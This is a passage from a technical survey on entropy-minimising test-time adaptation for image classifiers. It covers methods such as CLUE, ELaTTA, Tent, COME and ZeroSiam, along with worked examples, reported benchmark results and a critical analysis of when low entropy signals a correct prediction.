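CLUE's distance term is a penalty, so a large enough fall in entropy can outweigh it and the search may end far from the original. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) replaced the penalty with a hard limit in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*. Their δ-CLUE keeps the code within a distance δ of the encoder's original code z₀. Whenever a gradient step takes the code outside this ball, the method pulls it back to the surface:

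z ← z₀ + δ (z − z₀)/‖z − z₀‖

With this limit in place, Ley and colleagues could drop the distance term and minimise entropy alone. Starting the search from many random points in the ball gave them many different low-entropy codes. The classifier confidently labelled some nearby versions of one ambiguous digit as a 7 and others as a 9.

That is useful in an explanation because it shows a person both ways to resolve the ambiguity. If the method were used for correction, the starting point would determine whether the result was a 7 or a 9. The ball guarantees that the result resembles the original, but this doesn't establish which digit is correct, because an ambiguous original resembles both.

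One extension of this idea optimises several codes together and rewards differences between them. In another, Ley and colleagues avoided the search at test time by learning one fixed shift for each pair of classes, which takes uncertain inputs of class i to confident inputs of class j. Applying the shift is fast, but somebody has to choose the pair of classes first.

In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) used no generative model. They changed the input directly, one feature at a time, until an ensemble of classifiers assigned high probability to a class the user had chosen. They relied on the ensemble, instead of a decoder, for realism. Its members tend to disagree about inputs unlike the training data, so an input they all agree on is more likely to be realistic. They adapted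 their search procedure from one that other researchers had designed to generate adversarial examples.

Schut and colleagues point out that the method doesn't need a separate entropy term, because full certainty about the chosen class already brings the entropy to zero. In their example, an image of a 9 becomes a clear 4 that the classifier labels with confidence. Entropy therefore reaches its minimum for any class that the search can drive to full certainty, and minimizing it doesn't favor one of these classes over another.

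### ELaTTA: a search along sixteen directions

Unlike CLUE, ELaTTA uses the altered code to make the final prediction. Luo and colleagues designed it for small devices that can run a network but don't have the memory for backpropagation.

The preparation happens once, before deployment. The encoder computes latent codes for a sample of ordinary images, and a singular value decomposition finds the directions along which these codes vary most. For ViT-Base, a transformer whose latent code has 768 numbers, Luo and colleagues kept 16 directions. These form the columns of a matrix V, which takes up 0.05 MB, compared with 330 MB for the model.

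At test time the encoder runs once and produces the image's code h. ELaTTA then looks for 16 coefficients p such that the shifted code

h′ = h + Vp

gives a low-entropy prediction. It searches with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that improves a random search from round to round. In the first round it draws about 12 sets of coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero, calculates the entropy for each and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also adjusts the spread. After eight rounds ELaTTA has tried about 100 candidates and returns the prediction of the one with the lowest entropy. Each candidate needs only the final layer, so the whole search costs little more than an ordinary prediction.

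Luo and colleagues argue that this is safer than following the gradient from a single point. CMA-ES in effect lowers the average entropy over a neighbourhood, which should favour regions where the prediction is stable rather than those next to a decision boundary. However, ELaTTA in the end returns the single candidate with the lowest entropy without checking its neighbours, which weakens this argument.

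The directions limit the update in a more precise way. Let h* be the code that the image would have had without corruption, and split the error h − h* into a part e∥ that lies along the 16 directions and a part e⊥ at right angles to them. Luo and colleagues show that

‖h′ − h*‖² = ‖e∥ + Vp‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

The update can neither increase nor reduce the error at right angles to the 16 chosen directions. If a corrupted image's code lies far from the training codes in one of the other 752 dimensions, it stays just as far away in that dimension. Along the 16 directions, nothing in the objective makes Vp cancel the error, because h* is unknown and the search only measures entropy.

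The limit also applies to direction and not to distance. With a linear final layer, this has an awkward consequence. Take again the photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for deer, and suppose that each unit of movement along one direction adds 1 to the cat logit and 2 to the dog logit:

| Movement | Cat logit | Dog logit | Deer logit | Answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | −19 | 0 | Deer | 0.003 |
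| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Cat | 0.832 |
| +10 | 12 | 21 | 0 | Dog | 0.001 |

The entropy approaches zero both ways, and neither way leads to the original answer. A long enough move in almost any direction makes a linear layer certain of some class, and the direction determines which class. The photograph's own logits matter less as the move gets longer. ELaTTA has no distance penalty like CLUE's and no ball like δ-CLUE's, so the image stays relevant only because the search stops early.

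### How much depends on stopping in time

Luo and colleagues tested ELaTTA on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, treating each image separately. Accuracy rose from 55.03% without adaptation to 57.82%. They also varied the number of directions and the number of search rounds:

| Rounds | 8 directions | 16 directions | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.07% | 55.12% | 55.16% |
| 4 | 55.39% | 56.88% | 55.56% |
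| 8 | 51.40% | 57.82% | 57.22% |
| 10 | 50.01% | 52.44% | 53.24% |

With 16 directions, two extra rounds turn a gain of 2.8 points into a loss of 2.6. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the search fitting the unlabelled objective too closely, which is consistent with the example above. They compared the settings by accuracy on ImageNet-C, the benchmark used for the headline result, so a user with no labelled test images could not have known to stop at eight rounds.

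Results also depend heavily on the search method, which suggests that low entropy doesn't reliably mark the right answer. Uniform random search over the coefficients, with the same objective, gave 46.86%, about 8 points worse than leaving the codes alone. The precision of the coefficients hardly matters, since a version that allows each one only two values reached 57.63%.

The number of images used to find the directions has an even stranger effect on accuracy. With only 20 images, accuracy was 59.13%, better than the 57.82% from 50,000. With 1,000 it fell to 51.52%, and on images with artificial fog it fell from 72.8% to 7.3%. Luo and colleagues suggest that a small sample captures only the most stable directions, a medium one adds noisy directions, and a very large one averages the noise out. In support of this, using more directions made no difference with 30 images but lowered accuracy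 with 1,000. However, the preprint gives inconsistent results for 5,000 images and 16 directions, with 55.94% in one table and 57.82% in another.

The 50,000 images in the main experiment were the full ImageNet validation set, from which ImageNet-C is made. ELaTTA's directions therefore came from clean copies of the test images, without their labels. The good result with 20 images suggests that this overlap did not produce the gain, but using separate training images to find the directions would have been a better test.

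The gains on other shifts were of similar size or larger. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 65.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on sketches. For spoken commands under very loud background noise, a small recurrent network improved from 49.7% to 57.2%. The search could not recover the signal where corruption had destroyed most of it. A ResNet-50 classified 0.72% of low-contrast images correctly without adaptation and 0.25% with it.

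Most surprisingly, Luo and colleagues report that ELaTTA raised accuracy on uncorrupted images from 70.7% to 76.7% for ResNet-50 and from 71.0% to 79.9% for MobileNet-V4. They attribute these gains to small differences between training and test data and to the codes moving closer to the chosen subspace, but by their own equation the distance from that subspace cannot change. Because the search receives no new information about the image, gains of 6 to 9 points need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

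### Comparison with other single-image methods

Luo and colleagues compared ELaTTA with several methods that change other parts of the system. FOA adjusts prompts, which are extra inputs to a transformer, and uses only forward passes. T3A replaces the classifier's class vectors with prototypes built from test images. SURGEON updates weights by backpropagation but saves memory by storing fewer activations. MEMO, which averages over altered copies of the image, updates all the weights. The results on ImageNet-C with ViT-Base were:

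| Method | Accuracy | Computation (GFLOPs) | Peak memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.03% | – | – | – |
| FOA | 54.37% | 479 | 702 MB | 0.273 s |
| T3A | 56.26% | 16.9 | 718 MB | 0.124 s |
| MEMO | 56.34% | 1,096 | 8,632 MB | 1.009 s |
| SURGEON | 56.93% | 26.2 | 716 MB | 0.071 s |
| ELaTTA | 57.82% | 17.0 | 696 MB | 0.042 s |

The case for ELaTTA is stronger on computation than on accuracy. It needs about a sixty-fifth of MEMO's computation because only the final layer runs more than once. It is 0.9 points more accurate than SURGEON, a small lead given that two more search rounds would lower its accuracy by 5.4 points. Luo and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, one image at a time, with a reset after each image where the method allowed it. This puts T3A and FOA at a disadvantage, because both work better when they can use many images.

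The results also varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. MEMO raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.0% to 69.6%, while ELaTTA reached only 36.0%. On images with snow, MEMO lowered accuracy from 62.4% to 42.6% and ELaTTA raised it to 65.2%. ELaTTA's changes were mostly small and positive. Because MEMO can change the whole network, it could repair a fault that shifting the final code could not, but it could also do much more damage.

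The most similar method that Luo and colleagues identify is a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues for medical image segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel of a scan. It also updates latent codes and keeps the weights fixed, but it uses backpropagation and an objective designed for segmentation.

ELaTTA can also start the search for each image from the coefficients it found for the previous one, so 16 numbers carry over between images while all the weights stay fixed. When images with the same corruption arrived one after another, Luo and colleagues measured 59.79% accuracy, compared with 57.82% when every search started from zero.

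## What changes when many test inputs share one update?

An update to shared parameters changes the latent code of every image the network processes afterwards, so an update based on some images in a batch can correct the predictions for others. Sharing also creates a new way to lower entropy without improving the predictions, which is to assign every image the same class.

### Tent: new statistics, then entropy

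Tent, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2021, is the starting point for most later methods. It changes a network's *normalisation layers*. Such a layer takes the values x of one channel (one of the many features that the previous layer computes), subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

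The networks in these experiments normally use a μ and σ stored during training. Fog or noise changes the mean and spread of the features, so the stored values no longer fit. Tent processes each batch in two steps:

1. During the forward pass, it computes a new μ and σ for each channel from the current batch.
2. During the backward pass, it computes the gradient of the batch's average entropy and takes one step on every γ and β.

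The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. Wang and colleagues kept the other weights fixed because a deployed model's weights are its only record of its training data. When they updated all the parameters instead, the network never did better than it did without adaptation.

They used batches to avoid the trivial minimum of a single prediction's entropy. When many images share the parameters, no image can become more certain independently of the others. Let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of photograph i's logits with respect to the shared parameters, and g_j the entropy gradient at photograph j's logits. One step on a batch of N photographs then changes the logits of photograph i by about

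Δz_i = −(η/N) Σ_j J_i J_jᵀ g_j

The term with j = i comes from the photograph itself and pushes its prediction towards certainty. The other N − 1 terms come from the rest of the batch and can outweigh it, so the photograph's predicted class can change. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* compares this with k-means clustering, where a point can switch clusters after other points have moved the cluster centres.

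On ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%. The best single robust-training method in the comparison, which trains the network on adversarial noise, had 50.2%. Re-estimating the statistics without the entropy step gave 49.9%, so entropy minimisation contributed 5.9 points. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, re-estimating the statistics cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and entropy minimisation then lowered it to 14.3%. The fair baseline for entropy minimisation is therefore a network with re-estimated statistics.

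The learned scales and shifts also worked on images that Tent had not adapted to, so they did not just fit individual photographs. But Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, two test sets made by repeating the data collection for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On house numbers, Tent raised the error of a network trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Several methods have since outperformed Tent. *COME* (Zhang, Bian et al., 2024) reports accuracies of 52.8% for Tent and 62.1% for EATA on a ViT-Base transformer at the highest corruption severity. EATA gives more weight to low-entropy predictions, skips images whose predictions resemble earlier ones and penalises changes to the parameters. Replacing the entropy with COME's loss raised EATA's accuracy to 64.5%. These figures are not comparable with the 44.0% error, which comes from a different network and covers milder corruptions.

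### How much depends on the batch

The *Clustering View* paper reports what happens to Tent when each batch contains only one image:

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 8.8% | 18.0% |
| Tent, 1 image per batch | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Tent, 20 images per batch | 78.7% | 16.6% | 39.5% |

The accuracies in the middle row are what guessing would give with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The paper attributes the failure to entropy minimisation on single predictions, but one image also gives poor estimates of μ and σ. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) ran Tent one image at a time on ViT-Base, whose normalisation does not depend on the batch. Accuracy rose in all four groups of corruptions, for example from 8.1% to 28.8% on noise, so a small batch does not by itself cause the failure. The parameters carry over from one image to the next,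 so images share an update even when they arrive singly.

Batch statistics also fail when one batch mixes several kinds of corruption, because a single mean and standard deviation cannot fit them all. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which introduced the SAR method, found that larger batches help but still do worse than adapting to each corruption separately.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

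If Tent works because low-entropy predictions are usually right, it should need images that the network already classifies correctly. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* (2024), using ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They split the images into an adaptation set and a held-out set, then removed from the adaptation set every image that the unadapted network got right. The removed images made up 45% of that set and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set.

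Tent then adapted the network for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out images rose by 10.5 points, almost as much as the 12.4 points when no images were removed. When Press and colleagues removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten predictions, accuracy still rose by 7.9 points. Making wrong predictions more certain improved predictions for other images, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from features the images share.

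Chen and colleagues got a different result in a similar test at corruption severity 5. They adapted five networks only to images the networks had misclassified, one image at a time, and Tent lowered average accuracy on the full dataset from 29.0% to 21.7%. Stronger corruption, lower starting accuracy and single-image updates could each explain the difference.

Press and colleagues then tracked the latent codes (which they call embeddings) while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images. They used 16 ImageNet classes, divided the codes into 16 clusters with k-means, and computed a silhouette score and a shift distance. The silhouette score compares how close each code is to its own cluster and to neighbouring ones. To compute the shift distance, they paired each cluster centre with the average code of one class of clean images, choosing the pairs that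 minimised the total distance, and then averaged the distances within the pairs.

Accuracy first rose and then fell, with the turning point depending on the dataset. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases in both phases, but the shift distance changed little or decreased while accuracy rose, then grew as accuracy fell. In the first phase, tighter clusters went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70), and in the second, larger shift distances went with larger losses (−0.79).

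Press and colleagues conclude that entropy minimisation works while it gathers test images into clusters near the training images, and fails once the clusters drift away. The correlations are consistent with this but don't show that the drift causes the errors. The clean images used for reference also came from ImageNet's validation set, not its training set. Zhang and colleagues likewise saw accuracy rise and then fall on images with snow, and the network's uncertainty became a better and then a worse indicator of errors.

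### Estimating accuracy without labels

Monitoring the shift distance requires access to training data, so Press and colleagues use a simpler proxy and count the images whose predicted class changes during adaptation. A network that classifies a dataset well should already have well-separated clusters, so adaptation should change few predictions.

Their method, Weighted Flips, records the predictions for 1,000 images, adapts the network for 1,000 steps and classifies the same images again. Each changed label counts in proportion to how confident the original prediction was relative to the others, so a reversal of a confident prediction counts most. A curve fitted beforehand on labelled data converts the total x into an estimated accuracy in percent:

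f(x) = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

With no changed labels the estimate is 75.7%, and with a weighted total of 100 it is 47.3%.

Over 23 datasets, the Weighted Flips estimates of a ResNet-50's accuracy were off by 5.75 percentage points on average, compared with 8.17 for the best competing method. The competing method was more accurate on ImageNet-C, where its error was 2.23 points and that of Weighted Flips was 4.79. On ImageNet-A, Weighted Flips was off by 21.6 points. It can therefore provide a rough warning that a model is doing badly on a dataset, but it does not identify which predictions are wrong.

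### How a whole batch collapses

Take four photographs, two of cats followed by two of dogs, and a classifier with only these two classes. Let the gap be the cat logit minus the dog logit, so that a positive gap means the classifier predicts cat. The gaps start at 2, 1, −0.5 and −1, and all four predictions are correct. Suppose that an update can add the same shift to every gap or multiply every gap by the same scale, a simplified version of what Tent does to each channel:

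| Update | Gaps | Correct | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, −0.5, −1 | 4 of 4 | 0.548 |
| Add 2 | 4, 3, 1.5, 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.335 |
| Add 10 | 12, 11, 9.5, 9 | 2 of 4 | 0.001 |
| Multiply by 3 | 6, 3, −1.5, −3 | 4 of 4 | 0.219 |

Adding 10 makes the classifier label every photograph a cat, and larger shifts bring the entropy as close to zero as we like. This is called *collapse*. Sharing parameters prevents each photograph from reaching its own trivial minimum, but it doesn't prevent collapse.

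Gradient descent leads there from a batch with no errors if only the shift can change. The two-class formula gives each photograph's push on the shift as z p(1 − p), where z is its gap and p its probability of cat. The four pushes are 0.210, 0.197, −0.118 and −0.197, which add up to 0.092 in favour of cat. As the shift grows, the first dog's gap approaches zero, and its push towards dog disappears because the entropy gradient is zero at that point. Once its gap is positive, it pushes towards cat as well.

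### Keeping the average prediction spread out

One remedy is to subtract the entropy of the average prediction from the average entropy, which rewards variety across the batch. In the example, the average prediction initially gives cat a probability of 0.56 and has an entropy of 0.685. The average entropy is 0.548, so the combined objective starts at 0.548 − 0.685 = −0.137. It falls to −0.471 if the gaps triple but rises to about zero in the collapsed state, so minimising it no longer favours collapse. With the added term, the first step also moves the shift towards dog instead of cat.

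*Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to many classes. A batch of 64 images cannot represent 1,000 classes evenly, so the method keeps a running average of its predictions, weighted 90% to the previous average and 10% to the new batch. The loss penalises this average for departing from an expected class distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the expected distribution is uniform, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the entropy of the average.

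The expected distribution has to be roughly right. If all four photographs show cats, a uniform target pushes some of the predictions towards dog. *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which applies a similar term to patches of an image, assumes that the original list of classes still suits the test images.

The term is not enough on very long streams. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one corruption gradually gives way to another over 7.5 million images. They kept the difficulty constant within each run, so that a fall in accuracy could not come from harder images. These are the average accuracies of a ResNet-50:

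| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| SLR (Mummadi and colleagues' loss) | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| ETA (EATA without its parameter penalty) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

SLR did better than Tent but worse than no adaptation. Because SLR also uses a different confidence loss and the runs varied widely, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the variety term. The effect of the penalty on parameter changes is easier to isolate, because EATA is ETA with that penalty added. Adding it raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from 1.1% to 35.4%.

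### Resetting the model

RDumb restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It uses the same loss as ETA, so the rise in accuracy on CCC-Medium from 1.1% with ETA to 38.9% with RDumb shows the effect of the resets. The resets also helped ViT-Base, which scored 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems in long streams: early errors compound through later updates, and the model gradually loses what it learned in training. A reset removes both kinds of damage but also discards useful adaptation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and argues that no fixed interval between resets is likely to suit every stream.

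Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces the fixed schedule with resets triggered by a change in entropy or in the predicted distribution, and reports gains of 2 to 3 points over RDumb on CCC-Medium. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) instead adjusts the balance between adapting and preserving the model as it runs. It reports lower error than RDumb on four datasets at every reset frequency tested.

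A reset can also come too late. In Zhang and colleagues' test on images with snow, Tent averaged 10.5% accuracy on ViT-Base, compared with 24.5% without adaptation. The 50,000 images make only 782 batches of 64, so if the model were reset every 1,000 steps, the test would end before the first reset.

### COME: an option for "don't know"

COME changes the objective so that a prediction can become certain without choosing a class. It treats exp(z_k) as a measure of the evidence for class k and divides a total of 1 among K classes and an extra option for uncertainty. With S = Σ_k exp(z_k), the shares are

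b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1)/S for each class, and u = K/S for uncertainty.

For logits of 4, 2, 0 and 0, cat gets a share of 0.84, dog 0.10 and uncertainty 0.06. For weaker logits of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, cat gets 0.27, dog 0.10 and uncertainty 0.63. COME minimises the entropy of all these shares, so a prediction with little evidence can lower its entropy by increasing the uncertainty share. As written, the formula gives a class with a negative logit a negative share, whose logarithm is undefined, so an implementation must handle negative logits separately.

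COME also treats the length of the logit vector as a constant when it computes the gradient. This removes the direct incentive to lower entropy by making all the logits larger. Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using Tent on ViT-Base at the highest severity of ImageNet-C:

| Objective | Average accuracy | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 52.8% | 10.6% |
| "Don't know" option only | 52.7% | 10.4% |
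| Constant length only | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| Both | 61.2% | 51.7% |

Almost all the average gain comes from the constant length, although the worst case needs both changes. Accuracy rose by 48.2 points on snow and 32.5 on frost, where Tent had failed, but by only about 3.5 points on average for the other 13 corruptions. In a run through all 15 corruptions without resets, SAR's accuracy fell to 0.1% on fog, while SAR with COME's loss averaged 65.1% over the whole run.

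Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that limits the largest class probability. If adaptation changes the uncertainty share by at most δ from its original value u₀, the limit is

p_max ≤ 1/(1 + (K − 1) exp(−K/(u₀ − δ)))

Because u₀ is a share, it cannot exceed 1, so the exponential is at most e^(−K). The limit is at least 0.9996 for ten classes and practically 1 for ImageNet's 1,000. The theorem therefore allows almost complete certainty and can't explain the gains.

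### ZeroSiam: two predictions from one code

ZeroSiam adds a linear layer A between the encoder and the final layer. The final layer makes two predictions for each image: p from the ordinary latent code h and q from the altered code Ah. The added layer starts as the identity, so p and q are equal at first. The loss is

L = H(q) + KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gradient treats p as a constant, and each step updates A along with the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. The method returns p as its answer.

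Chen and colleagues reason that the easiest ways to lower entropy, such as enlarging every logit or favouring one class, are simple enough for a single linear layer to learn. The added layer should therefore learn them first, which moves q away from p, and the divergence terms penalise that difference. As evidence, they found that A moved further from the identity when the stream of images was more imbalanced.

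In an ablation on ViT-Base with images arriving in class order, Tent reached 47.3% accuracy, ZeroSiam reached 64.1%, and ZeroSiam with a fixed random layer reached 60.7%. The version with the fixed layer kept about four-fifths of ZeroSiam's gain over Tent, so most of that gain cannot come from the layer learning to absorb shortcuts.

Chen and colleagues also compared several methods at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. The figures are average accuracies over five networks. DeYO is the method from *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, and the COME row uses DeYO as its base:

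| Method | Images in random order | Images in class order | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 33.5% | 30.9% | 14.3% |
| EATA | 47.5% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| DeYO | 43.5% | 43.1% | 38.1% |
| COME | 43.0% | 42.5% | 34.4% |
| ZeroSiam | 50.1% | 52.9% | 44.2% |

ZeroSiam had the best average in all three settings and took no longer to run than Tent. With mixed corruptions, though, EATA beat it on one of the five networks and DeYO beat it on another. COME did slightly worse than DeYO alone, so its gains with Tent and SAR on ViT-Base do not carry over to every method and network.

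ZeroSiam also did best when adapting to misclassified images, raising average accuracy from 29.0% to 52.0%, while Tent lowered it. However, collapse is still a minimum of the loss, contrary to Chen and colleagues' claim that the design rules this out. If p and q both assign all the probability to cat for every image, the entropy and both divergences are zero, the lowest possible loss. The added layer seems to steer the updates away from this state in practice.

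## When does low entropy indicate a correct prediction?

A collapsed network gives nearly every image a low-entropy prediction, and with 1,000 classes nearly all of those predictions are wrong. On ordinary test images, a well-trained classifier's low-entropy predictions are nearly all correct. The entropy values can look the same in both cases, so to interpret them we also need to know how often the classifier is wrong and how often its wrong predictions have low entropy.

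### Ranking, calibration and selective accuracy

The statement that low entropy indicates a correct prediction can mean three things, and each has its own measure.

"Low entropy indicates a correct prediction" can be a claim about *ranking*, meaning that low-entropy predictions are correct more often than high-entropy ones. The usual measure is the *error-detection AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if entropy separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if entropy carries no information about correctness.

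The claim that low entropy indicates a correct prediction can be about calibration, meaning that the classifier's probabilities match its observed accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between top probability and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar top probabilities.

*Selective accuracy* is the accuracy of predictions whose entropy is below a chosen threshold. In this sense, low entropy indicates a correct prediction if selective accuracy exceeds a required level, such as 95%. Methods that adapt only to low-entropy predictions, such as SAR, depend on this condition.

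Good calibration does not guarantee a high AUROC, or the reverse. If a classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.8 on every image and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but its AUROC is 0.5. Doubling the logits of a two-class classifier changes its calibration but not its AUROC, because the order of its predictions by confidence stays the same.

### Why the same entropy can mean different things

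Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images, and 70% of its correct predictions and 10% of its wrong ones fall below an entropy threshold. Out of 1,000 images, 560 of the 800 correct predictions and 20 of the 200 wrong ones have low entropy. So 560 of the 580 low-entropy predictions, or 96.6%, are correct.

Now fog reduces the classifier's accuracy to 40%. If the two rates stay the same, there are 280 correct and 60 wrong predictions below the threshold, and 82.4% of them are correct. If the fog also makes wrong predictions more confident, so that 40% of them have low entropy, the figure falls to 53.8%:

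| Overall accuracy | Correct predictions with low entropy | Wrong predictions with low entropy | Share of all images with low entropy | Accuracy of low-entropy predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 10% | 58% | 96.6% |
| 40% | 70% | 10% | 34% | 82.4% |
| 40% | 70% | 40% | 52% | 53.8% |

Bayes' rule gives the general relation in terms of odds:

odds of being correct, given low entropy = overall odds of being correct × (share of correct predictions with low entropy ÷ share of wrong predictions with low entropy)

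The ratio in brackets is 7 in the first two rows and 1.75 in the last. The AUROC depends on how entropy is distributed within the correct and the wrong predictions, but not on how many of each there are, so it is the same in the first two rows even though the accuracy of the low-entropy predictions differs by 14 points. Calibration also differs between these two rows. If the classifier assigns its low-entropy predictions an average probability of 0.966, this matches their accuracy in the first row but is overconfident in the second.

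Without labels, we can observe only the share of images with low entropy. This share is closer to its original value in the last row than in the middle one, even though the low-entropy predictions are much less accurate there. A stable share of low-entropy predictions therefore does not guarantee that those predictions are still accurate.

### Clean images

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured all three properties for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly and made 708 errors. Entropy ranked the predictions well, with an AUROC of 0.923. Only 8 of the 5,000 predictions with the lowest entropy were wrong.

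The network ranked its predictions well but was less well calibrated. Its expected calibration error was 0.049, and on a separate set of 1,000 images it was overconfident, with an average top probability of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4%.

Gogulapati looked for an entropy threshold that would keep the error rate of accepted predictions below 5%. He tested a fixed list of thresholds on 1,000 labelled images not used in training, computed an upper limit on the true error rate for each, and chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping this limit below 5%. The chosen threshold accepted 846 of the labelled images, 15 of which were misclassified, and its upper limit was 4.03%. On the test images, it accepted 84.8% of the predictions, and 2.05% of those were wrong. With only 250 labelled images, the limits were looser and the chosen threshold accepted 70.8%.

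These results come from one training run and include no corrupted images. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. Bayes' rule shows what could happen otherwise, if overall accuracy fell to 40% but the low-entropy shares of correct and wrong predictions stayed as they were:

| Threshold | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy if overall accuracy fell to 40% |
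|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for 5% error | 89.4% | 24.6% | 97.9% | 70.8% |
| Lowest-entropy half | 53.7% | 1.1% | 99.8% | 96.9% |

The stricter threshold would remain much more reliable after the shift, though it would accept only 22% of the images. The calculation probably overestimates reliability, because a shift that lowers accuracy can also cause more of the wrong predictions to have low entropy.

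### Corrupted images and new domains

Ranking can stay fairly accurate under distribution shift. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested several ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C. For a ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 0.878 on clean images and averaged 0.854 over the 77 shifted sets.

Shin and Kim ranked predictions by top probability rather than entropy. In Gogulapati's test, the two rankings were almost identical, but they can differ more with 1,000 classes. A prediction with 0.5 on the top class has an entropy of 0.69 if the other 0.5 is on one class, and 4.15 if it is spread evenly over the other 999. The results for top probability are therefore only a rough guide to entropy on ImageNet.

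An AUROC of 0.854 doesn't measure how many low-entropy predictions are correct. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checks this for the predictions that several methods select for adaptation. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. A network trains on one style and is tested on the other three. The method DeYO selected 28% of the test images, and Nguyen and colleagues state that "only 15% were correctly predicted".

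The 15% could be a share of the selected images or of all images, but their other results point to all images. They report that about 60–70% of selected predictions are correct across their datasets, which would be inconsistent with only 15% of the selected PACS predictions being correct. On ImageNet-C, they list 13.7% of images as selected and 9.2% as correctly used, so 67% of the selected images were correctly used. If the PACS figures are read the same way, about 54% of the selected predictions were correct (15% out of 28%).

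Even 54% is surprisingly low compared with DeYO's average accuracy of 75.2% on all PACS images. The selection figures may come from a harder pair of styles than average. In addition to low entropy, DeYO requires that the probability of the predicted class fall when the image's patches are shuffled. This test is intended to exclude predictions that don't depend on the object's shape.

SAR's selection is a more direct test, because it uses only an entropy threshold. Nguyen and colleagues' figures imply the following accuracies:

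| Dataset | Images selected | Selected and correct | Accuracy of selected predictions | SAR's accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 19.6% | 12.1% | 61.7% | 58.1% |
| Office-Home | 31.8% | 18.9% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 13.1% | 8.2% | 62.6% | 38.0% to 54.0%, depending on the network |

On ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs, low-entropy predictions were more accurate than the rest. On Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in four styles, they were no more accurate than average. On ColoredMNIST, where the colour of a digit misleads the network, they were only slightly more accurate. The comparison is rough because the selection and accuracy figures may cover different runs, but it suggests that results on corrupted photographs may not carry over to new styles or misleading colours.

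### Why entropy can be low far from the training data

A network can make a low-entropy prediction for an image unlike any it saw in training. Suppose the latent code is a single number h, and the cat logit minus the dog logit is 2h. In training, cat codes lie around 2 and dog codes around −2. The network then gives a typical cat image a logit gap of 4, a cat probability of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.09.

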